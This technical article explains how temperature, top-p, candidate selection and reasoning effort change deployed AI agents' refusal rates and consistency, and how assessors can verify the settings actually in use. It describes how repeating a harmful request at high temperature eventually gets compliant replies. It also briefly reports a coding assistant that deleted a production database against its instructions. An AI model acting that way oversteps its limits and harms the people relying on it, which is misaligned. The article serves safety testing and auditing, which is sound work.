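# How Decoding Settings Change the Risk of Deployed AI Agents

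## How a language model agent chooses its next action

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. A language model agent combines a model with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Because the model supplies only probabilities, the decoding settings determine which output the agent uses. These settings include the temperature, limits such as top-p on which tokens can be chosen, the number of candidate outputs, and the rule for choosing among them.

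Decoding settings are separate from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can change these settings with one line in a request, and an agent with the same weights may then refuse, take risks or contradict itself at different rates. A safety test run under one group of settings may therefore not show how the agent will behave when it is deployed with different ones.

### From scores to a token

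At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds more than 100,000 tokens. A function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With temperature T, a token i with score z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between scores matter: the odds of one token against another are exp(gap/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the odds as the model gave them. Lower values widen every gap and favour the likeliest token; higher values narrow the gaps and give unlikely tokens a better chance. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that no positive temperature changes the ranking of the tokens.

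Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of sampling one. Developers usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. This is a convention, because the temperature formula would divide by zero. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running models, treats any temperature below 0.00001 as a request for greedy decoding. Repeated runs at temperature 0 can still differ because of the underlying hardware and software. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both greedy decoding and sampling from one objective, which trades the expected score against a regularisation term. For temperature sampling, that term rewards spreading probability across tokens, and the temperature T is its weight. As T approaches zero, this reward disappears and only the most likely token is left.

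Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. In both cases, the engine then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a stick cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. Greedy decoding takes the longest piece without a throw, truncation discards the shortest pieces and stretches the rest to the stick's original length, and temperature resizes the pieces before the throw.

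*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) proposed top-p sampling because text from top-k sampling or from maximising probability was too predictable compared with human writing, while sampling from the whole vocabulary let in too many implausible words. By the paper's account, the number of plausible next words also varies from step to step, between one and about a thousand, and a fixed k cannot adjust to this.

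An example from Raschka shows how top-k and top-p differ. Five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-k of 3 and top-p of 0.8 both keep the first three. If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, the first two tokens have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.18, which add up to more than 0.8, so top-p keeps only those two. At a temperature of 2, top-p keeps four tokens, while top-k keeps three at both temperatures.

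### From tokens to tool calls

After each draw, the engine appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. This same loop produces an agent's actions. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4*, a guide to one of the company's open models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the prompt describes a weather function that the model may use. The model generates a short text in a set format, containing the function's name and the argument "Tokyo, JP". The application parses that text, runs the function, and adds the result (15 degrees, sunny) to the conversation. The model then generates its answer. Hugging Face's *Tool use* documentation states that the model only requests a call and that the developer's software has to carry it out.

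A language model agent decides whether to call a tool, which tool to call and what arguments to pass by choosing tokens, so the temperature affects all of these decisions. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, as Gemma 4 can, the temperature affects the reasoning too. A change of one or two tokens in a file path can point a call at a different file. After the software runs a call, it adds the result to the text that the model uses for every later choice. Two runs that differ at one token can therefore end up with different search results, files on disk and errors to repair, and by the tenth step they may face different decisions. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that ran tens to a few hundred commands and edits per task, where one malformed command could end the attempt.

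Some settings constrain the agent's action directly. vLLM's *Tool Calling* page lists several modes. In "auto" mode, the model generates freely and a parser looks for tool calls in the text. In "none" mode, the model produces no tool calls, and in "required" mode, it must produce at least one. The "required" mode matters for safety assessment because the model can no longer give a plain refusal in words. The engine enforces this mode by blocking tokens that would break the required format, so it is a decoding setting, just as temperature is.

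### When settings interact

Suppose an agent has received a request it should refuse, and only two next tokens are possible, "refuse" and "comply". "Refuse" scores 3 higher than "comply". (Real replies have many tokens, but the early ones influence the rest.) At a temperature of 1, the odds of refusing are exp(3), or about 20 to 1, and "comply" has a probability of 4.7%. The odds rise to about 400 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to about 7 to 1 at 1.5. The table also shows the effect of adding a top-p of 0.9, applied either before or after temperature.

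| Temperature | Comply, no truncation | Comply, temperature first, then top-p 0.9 | Comply, top-p 0.9 first, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0% |

Without truncation, the risk rises smoothly with temperature, but it jumps when top-p is applied after temperature. At a temperature of 1, "refuse" has 95.3% of the probability, which meets the 0.9 requirement by itself, so top-p removes "comply". At 1.5, "refuse" has only 88.1%, so top-p keeps "comply" with its full 11.9%. At T = 3/ln 9, or about 1.37, the agent goes from never complying to complying one time in ten. A tester who drew a million samples at a temperature of 1 would see no failures and have no warning of the jump.

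The last column depends on the order in which the engine applies temperature and top-p. vLLM applies temperature first. llama.cpp, another popular engine, applies it last by default, according to Debian's manual page for its server, *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*. Top-p then works on the model's original probabilities and removes comply at every temperature. With a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.9, the compliance rate is therefore 11.9% on vLLM and zero on llama.cpp.

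Thresholds also make the outcome sensitive to small changes in the scores. The llama.cpp defaults are a temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05 (min-p drops tokens whose probability is below that fraction of the top token's). In the example, the probability of refuse is just above 0.95, so comply is removed. If the gap between their scores narrowed from 3 to 2.9, comply would pass both top-p and min-p and be chosen with a probability of 2.6%. A small change of wording in the prompt could plausibly narrow the gap that much.

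Small probabilities also add up over a run. If an agent faced the same choice at twenty steps, with no truncation and independent draws, 62% of runs at a temperature of 1 would include at least one "comply", compared with about 5% at 0.5. Real steps are not independent, since each one changes the text behind the next, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect.

In real models, this effect is large at high temperatures. Roush and colleagues applied temperature first and counted how many tokens a top-p of 0.9 kept per step across ten models. The median rose from 2 tokens at a temperature of 1 to about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. Coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B resolved 33 to 37% of 100 software issues at a temperature of 1, whichever truncation rule they used. At a temperature of 2, agents with top-p or top-k resolved none because their commands turned into garbled text within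 a few turns, while agents with a rule that keeps the same tokens at every temperature resolved 51%.

Few deployed systems use temperatures that high. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts the usual defaults between 0.6 and 1.0, and found that reversing the order of temperature and truncation changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at 0.7 and 1.0. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary performance but less so about safety, because La Rosa measured accuracy on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. If the probability of an unsafe action rose from zero to one in fifty, such an average would barely change.

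### Choosing among whole outputs

Temperature, top-p and top-k affect how the model picks each token. Developers can also generate several complete outputs and choose among them. An output may be an answer, a proposed tool call or a run, which is one complete attempt at a task.

In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n candidate outputs from the model and uses the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a set of software tests, or another language model. The result depends on both what the model tends to produce and what the scorer rates highly, and changing n changes the probability of any given output.

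Reranking means reordering candidates by a score other than the model's own probability and using the top one. The candidates can be independent draws from a single model, proposals from several models, or the results of a search procedure. The score can measure quality or safety.

Self-consistency voting samples several answers from the model and uses the most common one. It needs no scorer, but a program must be able to tell when two answers match, as it can with numbers or a choice between "approve" and "reject". Voting selects the model's most likely answer more often than a single sample would, whether that answer is good or bad.

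All of these methods depend on the token-level settings. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, ten outputs from one model on the same prompt would be identical, so there would be nothing to choose between.

### Decoding as a hidden variable

A setting is a hidden variable when it affects a result but is not reported with it. "The model refused 97% of harmful requests" describes a model under particular decoding settings, even if the report omits them. The omission can matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, on repeated sampling, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped between safe and unsafe labels at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

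Gaps in reporting are common. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, covered 36 studies that asked models for answers or recommendations. Ten of the 36 repeated their queries, and two addressed temperature. Agent safety is a different field, but research on agents has gaps too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the paper behind SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding ability, half marks for disclosing its inference settings. That paper reports greedy decoding and one attempt per task, but leaves out top-p, top-k, the random seed, and the engine that ran its open-weight model. The first three should make little difference under greedy decoding, so the missing engine is the more serious gap, given how engines differ.

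Even careful studies can leave part of the configuration unknown. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a safety study, set the temperature to 0.2 and capped reply length. It left top-p, top-k and the seed at the provider's defaults, and did not record the exact model revision or the serving hardware. Unlike most studies, it discloses all this, but nobody can now rebuild the configuration it tested.

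When models run at different decoding settings, a ranking of them reflects both the models and their settings, and a reader can't separate the two from the ranking alone. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), for example, tested 15 models for refusal, running open models at their makers' recommended settings and closed models at temperature 0 where no recommendation existed. Each model kept its settings across all test conditions, so comparisons within a model are sound and only comparisons between models are affected.

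Developers generally don't base decoding settings on a safety analysis. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that they typically choose the temperature for each application by ad hoc experimentation.

### Refusal, risk-taking and consistency

Decoding can change several aspects of an agent's behavior, and evidence about one does not carry over to another. One aspect is whether the agent refuses requests. It should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, so a refusal rate means little without knowing which kind of request was tested.

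Risk-taking is choosing an action that breaks a rule or has a real chance of causing serious harm when a safer way to do the task was available. It arises in legitimate tasks, which the agent has no reason to refuse. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. They measure such behavior by how often an agent violates constraints and how severe the violations are. They keep both figures out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide a catastrophe that happens 1% of the time.

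An agent is consistent if it does the same thing each time it repeats a task under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar steps, and use similar amounts of time and money. For outcomes, they compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over tasks. The score for a task is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. If the same formula were applied to a prohibited action, an agent that took the action in every run would also score 1.

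The refuse/comply example shows why these measures should be kept separate. With refuse 3 points ahead and no truncation, lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.5 raises consistency from 0.58 to 0.99 and cuts compliance with the harmful request from 11.9% to 0.25%. If comply is 3 points ahead instead, the same temperature change raises consistency by the same amount but increases compliance from 88.1% to 99.75%.

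## Finding out which settings a deployed agent uses

A temperature of 0.2 in an agent's configuration file shows only what the developer asked for. The request may pass through a software library and a gateway (a service that forwards requests to many model providers through one interface), and either can change the value or drop it. The provider may then ignore the value or return an error. Customers can no longer set the temperature on the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To find out which settings an agent uses, an assessor has to follow a request from the agent's code to the model.

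### Following a request

1. Record the request as it leaves the agent's machine. The configuration file is a poor substitute, because libraries add values that the developer never wrote.
2. If the traffic goes through a gateway, find out what the gateway forwards for this particular model.
3. Note which model answered, and look up the provider's rules and defaults for that model on that date.
4. If the operator runs the model on its own servers, get the command that started the serving software and the default file that came with the weights.
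5. List every other model call behind an action. The software may draw several candidates and pick one, hand part of the task to a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts), or retry a declined request on a different model.

Some servers report the settings in their responses. *Reference Endpoints* (Open Responses, 2026), part of an open specification for model interfaces, requires each response to include the temperature and top-p "used for this response". These reported values are better evidence than the values in the request, but a server could ignore a requested value and still copy it into the response.

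Providers' own logs may not show which settings an agent used. On October 30, 2026, Google Cloud gave customers a log with one entry for every request, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google lists the model, region, token counts, latency and error code among the log's contents, but not sampling settings or reasoning level, so the deployer has to record those separately.

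Where the interface accepts a temperature, a tester can check whether it has any effect by using a prompt with many acceptable one-word answers, such as a request for a random city. Twenty draws at temperature 0 should give the same city almost every time, so a varied list is strong evidence that something has dropped the setting. If the most common city comes up 40% of the time at the default setting, the chance of getting it in all twenty draws with the temperature setting dropped is about one in 90 million. Matching answers could also come from a cache, which the tester should turn off. Smaller differences in temperature take more draws to detect. If two answers split 90 to 10 at a temperature of 1, they split about 96 to 4 at 0.7, and a tester needs roughly 300 draws at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

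### What the providers allow

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic stopped letting customers change temperature, top-p or top-k. Requests to that model or Claude Opus 5 return an error if they set any of the three to a non-default value. Most of Anthropic's software development kits still define these fields, so code that sets them passes type checks and fails only when it runs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise says to omit all three for the current models. Those models also reject requests that force a tool call, so customers can't use "required" mode.

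OpenAI's rules depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists temperature, top-p and log probabilities as supported only when the model's effort is "none", the default. Requests that include these parameters at any other effort fail, and older models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reject them altogether. A developer who raises GPT-5.4's effort from "none" to "medium" must therefore also stop setting the temperature, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The rules confused customers enough that one posted *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's forum, asking for a definitive table.

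The exception no longer applies to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top-p and log probabilities as unsupported and tells developers who used an effort of "none" or "minimal" to switch to "low". Without log probabilities, a safety tester can learn about rare tokens only by drawing samples. In the refuse/comply example with a top-p of 0.9, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives no warning, but a single request would show "comply" at 4.7% if the engine reported probabilities from before truncation.

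For Gemini 3, Google Cloud strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. It gave no figures, but the warning is still a reason not to test Gemini 3 at temperature 0 to get repeatable results, since the tester may see failures that users never encounter.

Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released in July 2026, Google ignores the values developers set for temperature, top-p and top-k. The request still succeeds, so developers get no warning. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* still lists defaults of 1.0, 0.95 and 64, respectively, which are the best available evidence of the values in use. Setting a custom frequency or presence penalty does cause an error.

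Google Cloud tells developers to remove all of these parameters for Gemini 4. Google had announced that model generations after 3.6 would return an error for temperature, top-p and top-k, but its Gemini 4 checklist specifies errors for outdated reasoning settings and none for the sampling parameters. Neon, a database company unrelated to the Gemini model of that name, lists temperature as supported for Gemini 4 Argon on one of its gateway's endpoints but not on another. "Supported" could mean that the value has an effect or only that the request goes through, and the city test would show which.

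| Model | Temperature and top-p | Default reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Error for non-default values | High |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit; some values return an error | High |
| GPT-5.4 | Available only at effort "none" | None |
| GPT-6.2 | Unsupported | OpenAI suggests starting at medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No effect | Medium |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Remove | Medium |
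| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | Remove | High |

### How a recorded setting can be false

A developer who gets an error knows that the setting did not take effect, but some gateways prevent the error. If a customer sends a temperature to Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, OpenRouter silently drops it and the request succeeds, although Anthropic's own interface would have rejected it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 5. LiteLLM, another gateway, returns an error when a customer sends a non-default temperature to Claude Fable 5.1. Depending on the gateway, an agent's log could therefore show a temperature of 0 for months even though the model never received that setting.

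A reasoning-effort setting can be lost in the same way. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning-effort field for Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the value on, unless the request also sets "verbosity", which takes precedence. A team that had set the effort to "low" in May and changed nothing may have seen its agent's behaviour shift in late June.

Libraries cause the opposite problem by adding values that nobody chose. In *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, lbesenyei, a user of the website software Drupal, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could return an error even when the user had specified no sampling values. The GitHub discussion *Bug: top_p incorrectly sent for gpt-5.2* describes a similar fault in LlamaIndex, a library for building agents, which sent a top-p value to GPT-5.2 at effort levels where the model rejects one.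 In both cases, the provider's error exposed the extra value. If the model had accepted the parameter, the library's default would have taken effect unnoticed. One reply in the LlamaIndex discussion suggests removing the parameter and logging a warning, which is reasonable as long as someone checks the logs.

A provider can also change which model a name refers to. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google had advised against setting a temperature on the older model, but it only began ignoring the parameter with newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. An agent that requested a temperature of 0.2 could therefore have run at 0.2 on October 7 and at Google's default the next day, even though its code and the temperature recorded in its log had not changed.

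On September 18, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. But Releasebot's copy of Google's announcements, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on November 2. Since December 1, Google has routed requests for them to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. From December 15, it will also route requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon and Carbon have the same default reasoning level, but Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks.

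Hosted agents make settings harder to find out, because a customer may name only the agent and let the provider choose the model. Google's Antigravity agent, which plans, writes code and browses the web on Google's servers, ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash by default after its release in July. Google then switched the default to Gemini 3.8 Flash (*What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*), and on November 12 to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Customers can specify a fixed model themselves, and should do so for safety-relevant deployments.

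A record can list every setting correctly and still misdescribe how an agent chooses its tokens if the serving software has a fault. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering report Anthropic published in September 2025, describes examples. In December 2024, engineers found that Anthropic's servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. When they later removed it, they exposed a deeper compiler bug. Some servers used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug made that method return wrong results for certain batch sizes. Its effects also varied with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running. A separate fault occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

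Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. No customer could have found these faults by checking settings, so an assessor also needs to monitor the agent's outputs over time. The assessor needs to record the date and time of each run as well, to match runs with a provider's later account of an incident.

### Selection layers and sub-agents

A full record of one request can still omit most of what determines an agent's action. If the agent's software generates eight candidates and a scorer picks one, the settings include the number of candidates and the scorer. Developers usually write this code themselves and providers don't document it, but it leaves traces in the agent's traffic. For example, Gemini 4 customers can't ask for several candidates in one request, so best-of-n on those models shows up as several nearly identical requests for a single step.

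A log that covers only the main agent's requests is incomplete if the agent uses sub-agents, which make their own requests, possibly to other models and at other effort levels. A model may start sub-agents without being told to. Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2, at its higher effort levels, using sub-agents to review its own work in a coding product, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. Such a log is also incomplete if the main model consults a second model through the Claude interface's "advisor" tool.

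Fallback models affect how often an agent refuses requests. Claude Fable 5.2 runs with safety classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. If the developer turns on automatic fallback, Anthropic retries most declined requests on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, without passing on Fable's earlier reasoning. A refusal rate measured without fallback covers only Fable and its filters. With fallback on, an older model will answer some of the requests that the filters declined, so the refusal rate users see also depends on that model. An assessor needs to know whether fallback is on and which model produced each reply.

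### Open-weight models

Operators who run an open-weight model on their own servers can inspect and change every setting discussed so far. Many keep the default values from a file, usually named generation_config.json, that the model's maker publishes with the weights. vLLM reads this file by default. Values set in a request override those in the file, which override vLLM's own defaults.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes with a file that sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. By default, vLLM uses those values for any request that doesn't set its own. If a developer sets the temperature to 1 but doesn't set top-p, the file's top-p of 0.9 still applies. If the operator starts vLLM with an option to ignore the file, requests without sampling values run at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. In the refuse/comply example, this would raise compliance with the harmful request from zero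 to 4.7%.

This problem is easier to fix than it is with hosted models. The operator can save the launch command, the file of default settings and the engine version, and send every value explicitly so that no default applies. The engine version matters because engines apply temperature and top-p in different orders.

### What deployers lose and what they keep

Removing the sampling controls has a safety benefit. When every customer runs a model at the provider's settings, nobody can accidentally deploy it at a temperature of 1.8. The provider's safety tests, if run at those settings, also cover the sampling that all customers get, although prompts, tools and surrounding software still differ. The change also means that older experiments that varied the temperature apply less directly to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 than to open-weight models and older hosted ones.

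As a result, deployers can neither set the values nor confirm them. Someone running a payments agent can't lower the temperature for the step that approves a transfer. An outsider can't work out the temperature from the model's outputs either, because doubling both the temperature and the model's token scores leaves its behaviour unchanged. Truncation is nearly as hard to detect, because in a sample of practical size, a token that top-p has removed looks the same as one with a probability of one in a million. If a provider changed either setting, customers might notice different behaviour but would struggle to identify the cause. Google's statement that Gemini 3 models manage their own sampling leaves open whether the values are constant from one request to the next.

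Google suggests using a system instruction with explicit rules for the task to make outputs more predictable. Such an instruction can help by making one answer much more likely than the rest, but the model still samples at random from the changed probabilities. The instruction belongs in the record as part of the prompt.

Reasoning effort is the main control that deployers still have. It changes how much reasoning the model writes before it acts, and the probabilities of later tokens depend on that text. It is not strictly a decoding setting, because it does not change how each token is sampled, but assessors should record it just as carefully.

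Providers' advice suggests that the effort setting affects what an agent does as well as how long it takes. Google Cloud, which calls this setting the thinking level, recommends lowering it when a model makes too many tool calls. For autonomous sub-agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google recommends raising it from the default of "minimal" so that they don't stop using tools too early. Neither recommendation comes with figures, and both concern usefulness rather than refusals or rule-breaking. They are a reason to test for safety effects at the effort level in use, but they don't show whether more effort makes an agent safer or less safe.

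The same effort level can also mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. For example, Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Defaults differ too. If a request leaves the setting out, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 at high. A developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 by changing only the model's name therefore also raises the effort, and Anthropic notes that the change shows up only as different cost, latency and results. Setting the effort explicitly prevents the level from changing unnoticed, and logging the number of reasoning tokens shows how much reasoning the model actually did.

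### A record sheet for each run

Comparing a test with the deployed agent requires a record of the settings used in each. The operator should note next to each value whether it comes from the request, the response, the provider's documentation or the operator's own server, and write "unknown" where there is no source.

| Item | What to log |
|---|---|
| Time and model | Date and time of each request; model name in the request and in the response |
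| Route | Provider, cloud platform, gateway and library, with versions |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k and any other values sent, or "none sent"; values in the response; documented defaults on that date |
| Reasoning effort | Level sent, or the documented default; reasoning tokens used |
| Tool mode | Auto, none or required |
| Serving software, if self-hosted | Engine and version, launch command, default file, order of temperature and truncation, seed, hardware |
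| Selection | Number of candidates, scorer or voting rule, and the candidates not used |
| Other models | Every sub-agent, advisor and fallback model, each with its own copy of this sheet |
| Warnings | Failed requests, retries and messages about missing or altered parameters |

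## What temperature and top-p do to refusals

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request on some attempts and comply with the same request on others. The average share of harmful requests it complies with usually changes much less, and sometimes falls. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 by showing that changing only the decoding settings could make open models with safety training give harmful answers.

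### Why the first few tokens matter

The refuse/comply example treated a whole reply as one choice between two tokens, and real refusals are fairly close to that. Once a reply opens with "I'm sorry, but", the model usually goes on to refuse, because it computes every later token from text that already contains an apology. If it samples "Sure" instead, a helpful answer becomes more likely for the same reason.

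In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, refused 91 of 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the rest refused in other words, so a changed opening puts a refusal at risk but does not always end it.

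A model's internal state indicates whether it is likely to refuse before it generates the first word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model would refuse under greedy decoding and one that it would answer, the classifier scored the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Temperature acts later, when the engine samples tokens, and an unlucky draw can turn the reply away from a refusal.

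An early token can also change without any random draw. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with copies that store the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which barely affects the probabilities. Kaya started each answer with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue greedily. The safety label differed between original and copy on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for the three models. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

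### Average compliance and flip rate

The average compliance rate is the share of all replies that comply with a harmful request. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes between repeated samples. Suppose a tester has ten harmful prompts and draws five replies to each, with no truncation. "Refuse" scores 3 higher than "comply" on five of the prompts and 3 lower on the other five.

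| Temperature | Average compliance | Expected flip rate | Prompts with at least one compliant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 22% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 47% | 73% |

A higher temperature brings every prompt closer to an even split between refusing and complying. The model complies more often where it used to refuse and less often where it used to comply, so the average compliance rate can stay the same while individual answers become much less predictable. If "refuse" is the more likely answer on eight of the ten prompts, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increases average compliance only from 20% to 27%, but increases the flip rate from 1% to 47%.

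Flip rates also depend on how many replies the tester draws per prompt. With twenty replies, the flip rate at a temperature of 1 would be 62% instead of 22% for the same model and prompts. Flip rates from studies that draw different numbers of replies per prompt are therefore not comparable.

Real models show a similar pattern. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeated the 2023 experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, with 100 harmful prompts, 49 decoding settings and 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful reply among the 49 rose with temperature. The chance of a harmful reply fell for many prompts, but for others it rose from almost zero to a small value. A 1% chance per reply gives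 about a 39% chance of at least one harmful reply in 49.

The average describes the risk from users who ask once, but refusals offer much less protection against someone who can repeat a request until the model complies. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, with no jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). They got at least one reply labelled harmful for 83% of the requests. That figure overstates the danger, since they judged many of the requests harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

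The scoring method can matter as much as the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of the harmful goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% when a model graded the content of the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Some replies that contain no refusal phrase are still useless or incoherent, and repeated sampling produces more of them.

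### How often refusals flip

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (October 2026 version) gives flip rates for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks on each model, using four temperatures and five random seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen turned off top-p and top-k, so the differences between rows reflect temperature alone.

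| Flip rate at temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Much of the increase comes between 0 and 0.3, so even a "low" temperature of 0.3 loses a good part of the stability of greedy decoding. Yet compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns against reading this as better safety, since a higher temperature may produce less coherent replies that don't engage with the request. The 3.0% also excludes partial compliance, so it doesn't show that the models refused more.

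Some flips are only between a refusal and a hedged answer. With three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance), 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once across their twenty replies. The figure drops to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. Instability was concentrated in requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

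Most safety benchmarks take one reply per prompt. Larsen checked how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the five replies at the same temperature. The two agreed for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures overstate how reliable a single reply is, because that reply is one of the five used to determine the majority. They also count a prompt as refused if the model complies once or twice in five tries, although an attacker who can retry needs only one compliant reply. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, 454 produced at least one fully compliant reply in twenty. For half of those, the expected number of tries before the first success was two or fewer.

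The study is limited by the size of its models, and its exact percentages also depend on the judge. Larsen used two judge models. Their agreement on the replies both labelled had a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the replies on which both judges agreed cut the overall flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, which is still substantial.

Judge noise is especially a problem at temperature 0, where there are few flips. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text for all five seeds on 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1. More capable judges are also inconsistent. In two tests in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), GPT-6 Astra changed its decision on 7.5% and 4.0% of identical re-runs.

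Some of the remaining flips come from the serving engine, because the other requests it processes at the same time can slightly alter its arithmetic. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* puts the effect on safety labels at 0.51%, or 0.16% after a review found that only 17 of 63 suspected flips were genuine. In a follow-up on 55 suspected flips, 22 recurred on standard vLLM and none did with a vLLM option that removes the dependence on other requests. An assessor checking whether a model really changes its answer at temperature 0 should turn on that option and read the replies that flip.

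### Whether the average moves

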